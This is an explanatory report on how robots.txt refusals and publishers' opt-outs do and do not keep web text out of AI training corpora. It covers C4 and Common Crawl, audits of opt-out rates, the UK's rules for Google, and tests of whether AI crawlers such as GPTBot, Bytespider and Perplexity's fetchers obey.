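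LAION, a German nonprofit, downloaded images to check them against their captions, and a photographer later sued over this. But it published only the images' addresses and captions, so each site has another chance to refuse when someone downloads its images. By default, img2dataset, a popular program for such downloads, skips an image if the server's reply includes a "noai" header. Sites have no such chance with text corpora such as C4, because a developer downloads the text itself and never contacts the sites it came from.

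### A page from April 2019

Suppose the newspaper published its flood article in early 2019, when its robots.txt allowed every crawler to access the news pages. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, fetched the article that April. Common Crawl published the page and the newspaper's robots.txt in separate sets of files. Google's researchers took the text version of the article, which passed their filters and entered C4 with its URL and the time of the crawl.

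In August 2023 the newspaper added robots.txt rules blocking GPTBot and CCBot. Both crawlers stopped visiting, but the rules did not affect the 2019 crawl, C4 or the copies of C4 on developers' own machines. In 2024 a developer trained a model on C4, including the flood article, and no one involved at any stage had disobeyed robots.txt.

The Allen Institute for AI included C4 in its Dolma dataset and trained its language model OLMo, released in February 2024, on a sample of Dolma. Because OLMo was trained on only a sample, an article in C4 was not necessarily in its training data.

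The signal does not stay with the page because CCBot checks robots.txt only to decide whether to fetch a page. The page's presence in the archive is the only trace of that decision in the corpus, and it shows only that CCBot was allowed to fetch the page on a certain day. Looking up the archived robots.txt would seldom help for a page from 2019, because the large developers had not yet published separate crawler names for training, so site operators had none to refuse. Illyes and Thomson's 2026 draft would not help the newspaper either, because it also goes by the date of the crawl.

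The developer could instead check the newspaper's current robots.txt before training in 2024 and drop the article if the file disallows it. This takes one request per site, far less work than the original crawl. Parked domains, which caused problems for the Internet Archive, could cause errors here too, but the corpus would lose only some replaceable text. A more serious problem is that a site may have moved, closed or changed its path names since 2019. When Longpre and others audited C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma in 2024, they had to assemble the history of the sites' rules from sources outside the corpora.

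### Copies on other sites, bought scrapes and generated text

Even if a newspaper had refused every crawler from its first day online, its articles could still be in a corpus, because other sites quote, syndicate and mirror them, and each of those sites has its own robots.txt. Developers also remove duplicates. If they keep a mirror's copy and discard the original, the corpus will list the article under the mirror's address, and a later search for the original publisher's domain will miss it.

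There is little public evidence of how much refused text is obtained this way. Bloomberg's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports an allegation that Perplexity, an AI search company, copied CNN's content from third-party platforms as well as from CNN itself. The suit covers more than 17,000 items, but that count is not limited to items from third parties. CNN's complaint concerns a search index used to answer questions, and there has been no finding yet about training. Publishers have also begun to restrict the Internet Archive in case AI companies collect their articles there, though these restrictions do not show how much developers have taken. Techdirt, citing an analysis by Nieman Lab, reported in June 2026 that more than 340 local news sites in the United States were limiting the Archive's access.

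Developers can also buy pages that someone else has scraped. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports that the New York Times and a group of regional newspapers accuse Brave, which makes a browser and a search engine, of selling scraped news to leading AI companies as training data. If they are right, a publisher that wanted to keep its pages out of training data would have had to block Brave's crawler as well as the AI developers' own.

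Free datasets create the same problem without a sale. *Adobe Faces Another Suit Over Alleged AI Training Piracy* (Atkins, 2026) reports a proposed class action over hundreds of thousands of books that Adobe allegedly used through two datasets, RedPajama and Common Crawl. Many such suits concern pirated book collections, which robots.txt on an author's own site could never have protected. Baack's count is better evidence that developers rely on free datasets, because it draws on the developers' own papers. Those papers show that most of the models in the sample used such datasets, but not how many of the pages came from sites that objected.

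Text generated by earlier models is the hardest to trace. A developer might train one model on the flood article, use it to generate millions of passages, and train a second model on those. Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI argue that the original rightsholders can then no longer be traced. This is plausible, because the generated passages have no web address at the newspaper and most may contain nothing recognisable from the article, but the researchers did not measure it. How much any one article influences the second model is unclear, and most articles may have almost no influence. A refusal covering every trace of such influence would also be very hard to define.

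### The dispute over removals from Common Crawl

Publishers asked Common Crawl to delete its old copies of their pages. On 4 November 2025 The Atlantic published an investigation, "The Nonprofit Doing the AI Industry's Dirty Work", which suggested that Common Crawl was lying to publishers. The New York Times and the Danish Rights Alliance, which acted on behalf of publishers, had each asked for removals. Common Crawl had agreed to the first request and confirmed the second, but according to The Atlantic, articles covered by both were still available. It also reported that the archive's search tool could show no captures for sites whose pages remained in the files.

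Common Crawl's executive director, Skrenta (2025), replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight*. He denied lying and said that the organisation had responded to every request as far as was technically possible. He wrote that Common Crawl cannot edit its archive files after publication "without breaking their integrity". Instead, it filters the addresses out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public tools and indices. He also wrote that a "no captures" result reflects how an index is built and is not evidence of deception.

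The reply supports The Atlantic on the central fact. Hiding an address from the index stops someone from looking up that page, but a developer who downloads the files in bulk still receives the page. It also makes the index less useful as an outside check, because a publisher that searches for its domain after asking for removal may find nothing even though its articles are still being distributed. Whether Common Crawl deceived anyone depends on what it told each publisher, and Skrenta says it was open that the removal work was slow and incomplete.

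The immutability argument is only partly convincing. The index locates each page by its position in a large file, so removing a page would shift the pages after it and break their index entries. Common Crawl could still publish a corrected file and a new index, at some expense. The News Media Alliance points out that Common Crawl reserves the right in its own terms to remove any crawled content at any time.

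Publishers also complain that the archive contains subscriber-only articles, while Skrenta says CCBot does not go behind paywalls. Both can be true because some sites send the whole article and rely on a script in the reader's browser to hide it. A crawler that does not run the script receives the full text.

Two months before the article, Common Crawl (2025) had begun publishing a registry of every legal opt-out request it received, to show users of the archive which material owners wanted excluded. Unlike robots.txt, the registry can be applied to copies made years ago, but it doesn't bind anyone. The News Media Alliance complained in its letter of 29 April 2026 that the registry was one of 27 links at the bottom of the home page and came with no instruction to leave the listed material alone. The Alliance asked Common Crawl to prohibit AI uses in its terms and to delete publishers' pages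 on request. It wrote that some members had been waiting more than two and a half years. According to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026), the letter covered opt-outs by 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today.

In June 2026 another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent a cease-and-desist letter. Tobitt reports that the group's lawyers were considering whether Common Crawl's earlier assurances amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation, since Common Crawl had allegedly confirmed some removals and later blamed technical costs for not completing them. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter. In *Q2 2026 Update*, posted that week, Skrenta (2026) wrote that Common Crawl was still developing the registry and contributing to the IETF's work on usage preferences, but he gave no account of deletions.

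### Deletion after training

Deleting the flood article from Common Crawl would not change models already trained on it or remove it from C4 or private copies, but it could affect future models. Baack found that developers typically combine the latest crawl with older ones, often going back years, so a page from 2019 can enter a new corpus long after its site has closed to crawlers. Unlike a block on CCBot, deletion would keep the article out of new corpora built from the archive.

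A publisher that has its pages deleted from Common Crawl before it sues may also lose some of its evidence. In its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the New York Times cited the large amount of its content in Common Crawl as evidence that the companies' models had been trained on its journalism. Common Crawl could preserve this evidence by deleting the text but keeping each page's address, date and digest. The publisher could then prove what the archive had contained without the archive supplying the article to anyone else.

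## 2023–2026: Websites begin to refuse AI training

In early 2023, website owners who objected to AI training had few ways to refuse it in robots.txt. They could disallow CCBot, which also kept their pages from researchers who used Common Crawl, or they could disallow every crawler and lose visitors from search engines. In August 2023, OpenAI published the name of its crawler, GPTBot, so that sites could block it specifically, and other developers followed with names for theirs. Estimates of how many sites refuse range from under 1% to more than half, depending on which sites a researcher counts, and many of the refusals come from hosting companies rather than the sites' owners.

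### Names for crawlers and names for uses

GPTBot and ClaudeBot are working crawlers, so an operator who disallows them can check the server log to see whether the visits stop. Google-Extended and Applebot-Extended have no crawlers of their own. Applebot fetches pages for Apple, and an operator refuses training by disallowing Applebot-Extended. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 names connected with AI, and three of them belong to no crawler: these two and Webzio-Extended, from the data supplier Webz.io.

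| Name in robots.txt | Who fetches the page | What a Disallow line asks for |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | GPTBot | OpenAI should not fetch the page |
| ClaudeBot | ClaudeBot | Anthropic should not fetch the page |
| Google-Extended | Googlebot and other Google crawlers | Google should not use the page for Gemini |
| Applebot-Extended | Applebot | Apple should not train on the page |

The "Extended" names express preferences about how content is used, but they are written as rules about fetching. An operator who distrusts OpenAI can block GPTBot at the server, but no crawler identifies itself as Google-Extended, so the server has no such requests to block. Blocking Googlebot instead would remove the site from Google Search.

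### The audit of 14,000 domains

The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers, made the first large measurement of how sites responded. Its 2024 paper, *Consent in Crisis*, by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, examined what the websites in the C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma datasets now permitted.

The researchers drew two samples of web domains. The "head" sample combined the 2,000 domains that had supplied the most tokens to each corpus, about 3,950 domains after overlaps. The random sample contained 10,000 of the 10.1 million domains that appear in all three corpora. Annotators labelled the whole head sample and 2,000 of the random domains by hand, noting, for example, whether a site published news or had a paywall. The researchers then collected monthly copies of each site's robots.txt and terms of service from the Wayback Machine, covering January 2016 to April 2024.

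A token counted as restricted if its domain closed the entire site to a crawler from at least one of seven organisations: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive.

| Restricted by robots.txt | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens in the three corpora | About 1% | 5–7% |
| Tokens from the head sample | Under 3% | 20–33% |
| Tokens from news sites in the head sample | 3% | Nearly 45% |

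All of this text was already in the corpora, so the percentages measure how much of an old collection came from sites that would refuse a new crawl. The definition is also loose, because a site counted as refusing if it refused just one organisation. In C4's head sample, sites refusing OpenAI accounted for 25.9% of tokens, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic, 9.8% for Google's AI name and 4.1% for Meta.

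Some of that spread probably reflects oversight more than preference. Among sites that refused at least one organisation on a slightly longer list, 91.5% refused OpenAI but only about 52% refused Cohere or Meta. Publishers have little obvious reason to object to one and not the others, and Longpre and colleagues suspect that operators did not know all the crawlers' names or could not keep up with them. They also found that 4.5% of websites disallowed "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", two names that Anthropic said it didn't use, but did not disallow ClaudeBot, its actual crawler.

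Liu and colleagues estimated that the audit's software misread about one robots.txt file in ten. They told the audit team, which corrected the software. An error of that size could shift individual figures but could hardly produce a tenfold rise in a year.

### Terms of service against robots.txt

Websites restricted crawling and AI use far more often in their terms of service than in robots.txt. By April 2024, about 45% of C4's tokens came from sites with such restrictions in their terms, while robots.txt restrictions covered about 5%. Longpre and colleagues found that the two often contradicted each other in C4's head sample. About 35% of the sample's tokens came from sites that prohibited crawling in their terms but had no restriction in robots.txt. Another 20% came from sites with at least a partial restriction in robots.txt but none in their terms. Only about 11% came from sites that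 prohibited crawling in their terms and also blocked an AI organisation's crawler from the whole site.

The mismatch between websites' terms of service and their robots.txt files comes partly from the formats. Terms of service can let visitors copy articles for private study but not to build a competing product, a distinction that robots.txt cannot express. Most crawlers, however, do not read terms of service.

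The 45% includes general bans on crawling, many of them older than ChatGPT, so it should not be taken as a measure of objection to AI. Terms that mention generative AI became common only in 2024. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) looked specifically for refusals of AI training or text and data mining in terms pages across five European countries, and estimated that fewer than 0.1% of reachable sites have them. The two studies cover very different websites, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the definition of refusal matters as well as the sample.

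### Why the percentages differ so much

The more recent studies seem to contradict one another because they chose their sites differently. Liu and colleagues followed sites that stayed among the 100,000 most popular for two years and had a robots.txt file throughout. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, fetched the robots.txt files of the million most visited sites, according to data from Google's Chrome browser. Lawenda crawled every domain that Common Crawl had recorded for Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, and added a random sample from Slovakia's official domain register.

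| Study | Date of data | Sites | Share that refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Top 2,000 domains by tokens | 26.5% |
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Random domains from the corpora | 3.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | October 2024 | 2,551 sites always in the top 5,000 | 12–14% |
| Liu and colleagues | October 2024 | 37,904 others always in the top 100,000 | 8–10% |
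| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | Top 1,000 | 25.2% (GPTBot only) |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | Top million | 10.6% (GPTBot only) |
| Lawenda | October 2026 | 3.4 million sites in five countries | 0.70% (Germany) to 3.82% (Czech Republic) |
| Lawenda | October 2026 | Random registered Slovak domains | 4.30% |

The low numbers at the bottom reflect differences between popular sites and others, and do not mean that refusal has declined. In the 2024 audit, half of the top 2,000 domains published news, compared with about 5% of the random sample, and a quarter had paywalls, compared with fewer than 2%. These popular sites earn money from their text. Most of the random sample were organisations' and personal websites, whose owners may welcome any mention. In Lawenda's data, sites on a popularity list refused 3.6 to 13 times as often as other sites in the same country,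 and the gap remained after accounting for hosting platform.

The top sites are the right sample for measuring how much heavily used text has closed, but estimating how many website owners object requires a random sample, and good ones are scarce. Many researchers take their lists of sites from Common Crawl, whose crawler skips sites that disallow it, so the lists omit some of the refusals the researchers want to count. In Slovakia, Lawenda found that 2.9% of the sites on Common Crawl's list refused AI training, compared with 4.8% of the sites missing from it. Lists built this way miss about a third of Slovak refusals.

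Refusals can also be temporary. Longpre and colleagues had forecast that another 7–11% of tokens from the head sample would be restricted by April 2025. Among the very largest sites, however, Liu and colleagues found that the increase in restrictions had levelled off and partly reversed by October 2024. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 sites removed their restrictions on GPTBot. Many belonged to publishers that had signed licences with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, Bild and Le Monde allowed OpenAI's crawlers but refused others. For publishers like these, a Disallow line seems less an objection to AI training than a way to start negotiating a price.

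### Refusals written by platforms

Few people who open a small online shop write a robots.txt file, because the shop's platform usually generates one. Lawenda therefore compared the files with the templates of known platforms to try to establish who had written each refusal. Lawenda classed files that matched no template but were identical on two or more sites as shared, which points to a plugin or a copied list, and the rest as individual.

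Of the 3.4 million sites, 45,837 refused. Platform defaults accounted for 78% of the Czech refusals and 71% of the Slovak ones, but only 15–20% in the other three countries. Nearly all the Czech and Slovak defaults came from the shop platform Shoptet. In August or early September 2026, Shoptet began adding the usage preference "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no" to its shops' files, in a format the network company Cloudflare had introduced a year earlier. The line was new on 23 of the 25 shops whose archived files Lawenda checked. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech refusal rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%, close to Germany's.

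Owners rarely change what a platform has chosen for them, as the uptake of different settings shows.

| Platform | What the owner has to do | Share of its sites that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Poland) | Act to admit AI crawlers | 95% |
| Shoptet | Act to remove the refusal | 60–67% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Act to refuse | 0.3–2.1% |
| Squarespace | Act to refuse | 0.2% |

Lawenda recognised Shoptet's shops by their robots.txt, so merchants who had replaced the whole file were not counted, which makes merchants look less likely to change the default than they are. The figure of three quarters also holds only for sites on Common Crawl's lists. In the random Slovak sample, defaults produced 30% of refusals and individual files 47%. The term "individual" overstates the owners' role, since a check of such files on the main lists suggested that software had generated 43% of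 them.

A Shoptet merchant who has never opened the settings page has not refused AI training in the ordinary sense, because Shoptet made the choice. The merchant may agree with it or may not care. Advertisers argued that Do Not Track didn't reflect users' choices after Microsoft turned it on by default, and an AI developer could make the same argument against Shoptet. But the argument also counts against treating silence as permission, because a shop on a platform that writes no rule about AI is open to GPTBot through the platform's choice, and its owner may know just as little about it. European courts have not settled whether a default counts as the rightholder's own decision.

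Lawenda describes three designs for such a setting: a default that the platform discloses, a question when the owner signs up, and no default at all. The question seems to provide the best evidence of consent, because each answer would be a decision somebody made. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked new customers whether to block AI crawlers. A disclosed default would protect more of the owners who never decide, but the platform would be deciding for them.

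### What artists know and can change

Most visual artists have an opinion about AI training, but many don't know about robots.txt. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 people who share their art online, two thirds of whom called themselves professionals, and found that 59% had never heard of it. After reading a short explanation, nearly all of this group understood roughly what it does, and three quarters of those who understood said they would probably use it. Most of the group also doubted that AI companies would respect it.

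Of 38 artists who had their own website and had already heard of robots.txt, 27 had not used it, most often because they did not know how. Nine said they had no control over the file. Others could edit the file on their own site but not on the platforms where they also posted work, like the photographer whose picture illustrates the newspaper's flood article.

The researchers then examined 1,182 artists' websites from the member lists of two American associations. More than three quarters used one of eight hosting services. The researchers opened an account with each service and found that only the paid version of Wix let customers edit robots.txt directly. The editing screen was confusing, and none of the artists had used it. Squarespace had a single switch to refuse AI crawlers, which 49 of its 293 artists had turned on. Carbonmade refused GPTBot and CCBot for every customer, while ArtStation,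 a large portfolio site, refused neither.

Liu and colleagues contrast the 17% of Squarespace artists who used the switch with the 75% in the survey who said they would probably use robots.txt, and attribute the gap to ignorance and poor design. Those probably explain part of the gap, but people also often say they will do something and then don't. The survey also reached artists through professional networks, where people worried about AI were probably more likely to answer.

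About 17% of the artists had turned on Squarespace's switch, compared with only 0.2% of Squarespace sites in the five European countries Lawenda studied. The dates and countries differ, but a gap this large suggests that many artists who use the switch do so deliberately. A refusal from an artist's Squarespace site is therefore much better evidence of its owner's wishes than one from a Shoptet shop, although a crawler's operator has no reason to treat them differently.

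### What remains open

If the sites that refuse differ from the sites that don't, a developer who respects the refusals gets a different sample of the web. News is the clearest case. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for accuracy and political leaning.

| Rating | Share of outlets refusing GPTBot |
|---|---|
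| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

Lawenda cites a similar result from Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues (2026), who found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Popularity alone did not explain the difference. However, Liu and colleagues found 79 sites with a rule explicitly allowing GPTBot, including shops, publishers with licences and popular right-wing misinformation sites.

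The gap seems recent. In September 2022, before these company-specific crawler names existed, 2.6% of politically balanced sites and 3.0% of strongly partisan ones refused CCBot. By 2025, 18.5% of balanced sites refused GPTBot, compared with about 7% of partisan ones.

The effect on actual corpora is less certain. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl that many developers use. Between its 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of tokens from outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the share from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. They do not claim that robots.txt caused these shifts, which could also reflect changes in the web over those five years and in the pages Common Crawl chooses each month. In their test of educational quality, however, the share of FineWeb's text that scored well rose from 8.3% before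 2022 to 9.7% afterwards, even though more than a fifth of the older educational text came from pages that now refuse CCBot.

A developer can correct some of the skew by giving more weight to the careful reporting it still has, or by buying licences. OpenAI has licences with large publishers, but a university laboratory that relies on Common Crawl usually has none. Longpre and colleagues warned that rules aimed at commercial developers would hurt academics and archives, and websites' refusals of CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, support the warning. Older crawls reduce the loss for everyone, but they contain no reporting on this year's events.

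### Refusing AI answers without leaving Google Search

Websites rarely refuse Google's search crawler. In C4's head sample, sites that refused it supplied 1.0% of tokens, while sites that refused OpenAI supplied 25.9%. Websites' dependence on Google search gave the company an advantage when it began placing AI-written answers in its search results. Google-Extended does not cover the answers in AI Overviews and AI Mode, so a newspaper that wanted to stay in the ordinary results had no separate way to keep its content out of those answers.

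In October 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to set rules for Google alone. It imposed the first of these rules on 3 June 2026. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) cites publishers' lack of sufficient choice as one of the main reasons for the rule. Under the CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, Google must let publishers withhold pages collected for search from both training and grounding, in its search features and in products such as Gemini. Google may not lower sites in ordinary search results for using these controls, or get around a refusal by acquiring the same content from another source, which robots.txt does not prevent.

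On the day of the decision, Google began testing a switch in Search Console, its tool for site operators. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*, the company made the switch available worldwide on 31 August, although the British rules cover only what Google shows to people in the UK. The switch is all or nothing, so a publisher cannot leave AI Overviews and stay in AI Mode. Many organisations had asked the CMA for separate controls over training, grounding and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on selected material), and several wanted a control for each feature. The CMA extended the rules to fine-tuning but said it had not yet seen a convincing case for finer controls.

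A publisher that uses the switch keeps its ordinary ranking but loses any visitors the AI features would have sent. Until recently, nobody outside Google could tell how many visitors that was, because Google reported how often a site appeared in AI answers but not how often people clicked through. Abu-Fadel reported in November that Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site Trusted Reviews, said, "Everyone is holding off." Low use of the switch so far is therefore poor evidence that publishers are content with AI answers.

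Most of the requirement came into force on 3 December 2026, which was also Google's deadline for giving British publishers the click figures. Google must add controls for individual pages by 3 March 2027. It must also report regularly on its compliance, and the CMA can take enforcement action. The CMA has said it is ready to consider further measures, including payment for content, if the requirement does not secure "a fair exchange of value".

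## 2024–2026: Measuring whether AI crawlers obey

Outsiders can use a website's log to test whether crawlers obey robots.txt. In tests run between 2024 and 2026, most well-known training crawlers obeyed. Programs that fetch pages for AI assistants obeyed less often, and OpenAI changed its policy on these programs while researchers were still measuring.

### Nine crawlers on two test sites

Liu and colleagues surveyed artists, many of whom doubted that AI companies would respect robots.txt, and also tested the companies' crawlers. They built two small websites and linked to them from their own pages so that crawlers would find them. One site used a wildcard rule that barred all crawlers from the whole site, and the other named each AI crawler separately. The researchers recorded all visits for six months from September 2024.

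Nine AI crawlers visited the site without prompting from the researchers. Seven obeyed robots.txt: OpenAI's GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot, Amazonbot, Applebot and Meta-ExternalAgent. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file and fetched pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file, which puzzled the researchers because they had not asked ChatGPT about the site.

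Liu and colleagues compared this conduct with each company's documentation. They found no promise to respect robots.txt for Bytespider, ByteDance's crawler, which disobeyed it, or for Meta-ExternalAgent, which obeyed it. Perplexity had promised that PerplexityBot would respect robots.txt, but they could not test this because the crawler never visited.

The results are good evidence of how those seven crawlers treat a complete refusal. They are weaker evidence of how the crawlers behave when a site has content their developers want, because the two sites tested were new and had only basic text.

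### 130 bots on a university's websites

Kim and colleagues collected about 3.9 million requests to their university's 36 established websites over 40 days in early 2025. They grouped the requests into 761,956 sessions, ending a session after five minutes without activity. They identified 130 self-declared bots, programs that give a recognisable name.

The researchers put three versions of robots.txt on one busy site in turn, each for two weeks. The mildest set a waiting time between requests, and the stricter ones disallowed access to pages. For each bot, the researchers calculated the share of its activity that followed the rule then in effect and compared its behaviour across versions. The comparison matters because a bot that always visits slowly will comply with the waiting time even if it never reads robots.txt.

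Bots complied less as robots.txt rules became stricter. Crawlers for search engine optimisation, which gather data for firms that advise websites on their rankings, complied most. Search engine crawlers were among the least compliant, with AI assistants and AI data scrapers in between. On the sites whose rules stayed fixed, AI search crawlers rarely checked robots.txt.

Some of the drop in compliance under stricter rules may come from bots that never changed their behaviour, rather than from deliberate defiance. A bot that ignores robots.txt and fetches one page an hour complies with a delay rule by accident, but it breaks a rule that bars it from that page.

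The poor compliance of search engines also needs careful interpretation, because crawling norms had depended on their cooperation for the previous three decades. The group result is weak evidence about Google, since the busiest search crawler in the logs was YisouSpider, with 121,495 sessions, compared with 12,900 for Microsoft's bingbot and 9,103 for Googlebot.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

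Liu and colleagues tested a few crawlers that belong to known companies. Kim and colleagues also included tools that anyone can run, such as Scrapy, a free scraping program, and headless browsers, which load pages without displaying them. GPTBot could therefore obey even if many other bots do not.

The AI categories also mix crawlers from different companies. Across the 36 sites, Meta-ExternalAgent accounted for 12,837 sessions, GPTBot for 1,225, ClaudeBot for 684 and Bytespider for 561. If Bytespider behaved there as it did on the two test sites, it would have lowered the score for AI data scrapers even if OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers obeyed every rule. For a newspaper deciding whether to name GPTBot in its robots.txt file, GPTBot's own record is therefore a better guide than the average for its category.

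The studies also identified crawlers differently. Liu and colleagues checked crawlers' IP addresses against the companies' published lists, or against third-party reports where a company published none. Kim and colleagues sorted bots by the names they declared. They attribute some of the apparent disobedience by otherwise respectful bots to impostors using those bots' names.

### What a server log can and cannot show

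If the newspaper closes its news pages to AI crawlers and checks its log the next day, several kinds of event could mislead the editor.

| What happened | What the log shows | The likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot used a copy of robots.txt from that morning | GPTBot fetching a closed page | Accusing OpenAI of ignoring the rule |
| A scraper borrowed GPTBot's name | GPTBot fetching a closed page | Blaming OpenAI for someone else's visit |
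| An AI company's fetcher used a browser's name | An apparent human reader | Missing the visit |
| A chatbot got the article from a search index | A visit from the search engine's crawler | Concluding that no AI company has the article |

When a crawler falsely uses an honest company's name, its violations are counted against that company. Crawlers that don't identify themselves make their operators look more compliant than they are, because their violations aren't attributed to them. A site operator can check a visitor's IP address against the list published by the company it claims to represent, but Anthropic had not published a list for ClaudeBot when Liu and colleagues ran their tests. Cryptographic signatures on requests would let sites verify the identity of crawlers that adopt them.

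Fetchers that present themselves as browsers are harder to identify. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put a separate tag in every web address they gave to an AI service, so they could tell which service had caused a request, whatever name it used. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers gave their own names. The fetcher for xAI's chatbot Grok presented itself as Safari or Chrome on a Mac, so a publisher would not have found a company name in an ordinary log. It sent a median of six requests per question, and its requests came from more than a thousand networks.

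ChatGPT's store offers apps built by other developers, some of which fetch web pages through those developers' own servers. Liu and colleagues searched 5,000 leading apps, identified 23 of these outside fetchers and asked each to open the closed test sites. One fetcher read robots.txt and obeyed it. Another had a bug that made it request the file incorrectly, a third usually skipped the file, and the remaining 20 never requested it. ChatGPT's and Meta's built-in fetchers both obeyed robots.txt in the same round of tests, so whether ChatGPT respected the file depended on which app the person was using.

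A chatbot can also get a page through a search engine, without sending its own fetcher to the site. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, set up 20 websites that gave every visiting scraper different details. One scraper might read that Alice came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. The researchers then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot repeatedly gave details served only to one search engine's crawler, it had probably got them through that search engine.

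Many chatbots repeated such details, sometimes contrary to what their companies had said about their sources. Once a search engine had indexed a site, adding a robots.txt refusal or taking the site offline did little to keep its content out of the chatbots' answers. This can happen without any crawler breaking a rule, because the newspaper allowed the search crawler and the search engine then supplied the article to someone else.

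An AI assistant may read pages that it doesn't link to in its answer, so a researcher who examined only the links could miss them. For this reason, Lopez-Fonseca, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Do generative AI assistants respect robots.txt?*, trace web access "beyond visible answers".

### Why few requests for robots.txt can be innocent

A crawler that rarely requests robots.txt may still be obeying it. RFC 9309 lets a crawler keep a copy for up to 24 hours, so requests for the file need not rise with the number of pages fetched. Kim and colleagues' logs record 118,258 Applebot sessions. If Applebot had requested robots.txt from all 36 sites once a day for 40 days, it would have made 1,440 requests for the file, or about one for every 82 sessions, and stayed within the 24-hour limit.

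Chen and colleagues found that Claude-User, Anthropic's fetcher for users' requests, read robots.txt within a second before its first page request and applied the same rules to later ones. It made 99.9% of its page requests within an hour after requesting the file.

A crawler that goes weeks without reading robots.txt doesn't have that excuse, but a site has evidence of a broken rule only if the crawler fetched something the file disallowed. Requesting robots.txt also proves little by itself, as Bytespider's visits to the test sites showed. The most useful log evidence is therefore a record of requests for disallowed pages, made more than a day after the rule appeared, by a visitor whose identity has been verified.

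### The accusations against Perplexity

In June 2024 the magazine WIRED and a developer, Robb Knight, accused the AI search company Perplexity of taking pages from sites that had refused its crawler. WIRED set up a new website, asked Perplexity to summarise it and checked the server log. The visit came from an IP address missing from Perplexity's public list of addresses. Knight had seen the same address in a similar test, and it had visited sites owned by WIRED's publisher hundreds of times in the previous three months.

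Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, replied that WIRED's questions reflected a misunderstanding of how Perplexity and the internet work. He later told Fast Company that Perplexity was not ignoring robots.txt. He said it used outside crawlers as well as its own, and that one of the outside crawlers had made the visits WIRED identified. He would not name the contractor, citing a confidentiality agreement. Perplexity also said that fetching a page did not count as crawling if a user had typed its address into a question.

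The tests connect Perplexity's answers to visits from an undeclared address. Whether those visits broke the convention depends partly on whether robots.txt applies when a user has named the page. *Putting GenAI on Notice*, a legal paper from 2025, goes further than the tests support when it describes the company as having been "repeatedly caught ignoring robots.txt". Using a contractor is a poor defence in either case, because a publisher that refuses Perplexity has little protection if the company can get the same page from a supplier whose name it keeps secret.

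Cloudflare made a similar accusation in August 2025, with a better test. It registered new domains that no search engine had indexed and closed them to all bots. When asked about these domains, Perplexity still gave detailed answers about their content. Cloudflare reported that when sites blocked Perplexity's named crawlers, more requests came from undeclared addresses under an ordinary browser's name. It estimated these requests at 3 to 6 million a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared crawlers.

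Perplexity called Cloudflare's report a sales pitch. It said Cloudflare had wrongly blamed it for millions of requests from Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for many customers. Perplexity said it used Browserbase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that its assistant fetched pages only to answer people's questions and did not keep them for training.

The daily estimate may well be wrong, because Cloudflare had to infer who was behind the traffic, but the test on new domains does not depend on it. An old copy or a search index could hardly have supplied the answers, so someone had fetched the closed pages on Perplexity's behalf. The test does not show whether the pages were used for training, however, and Perplexity's broader defence depends on how fetches made for a user should be treated.

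### Fetches made for a user

OpenAI's practice changed during these disputes. When Liu and colleagues triggered ChatGPT-User in November 2024, it read and obeyed robots.txt. Cloudflare saw the same behavior when it compared ChatGPT-User with Perplexity in 2025. In December 2025, OpenAI added its exemption for ChatGPT-User to its documentation, a change PPC Land describes as a carve-out.

By autumn 2026, Chen and colleagues had seen no request for robots.txt from ChatGPT-User on their two test sites. They conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour the file. This goes slightly further than their experiment, because both sites allowed every crawler and so did not test whether the fetchers would obey a refusal. OpenAI's own policy provides most of the missing evidence for that company. The evidence for xAI is weaker, because its documentation doesn't mention the subject. The researchers could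 not tag the address of robots.txt, so they could not recognise a request for it from a fetcher that used a browser's name.

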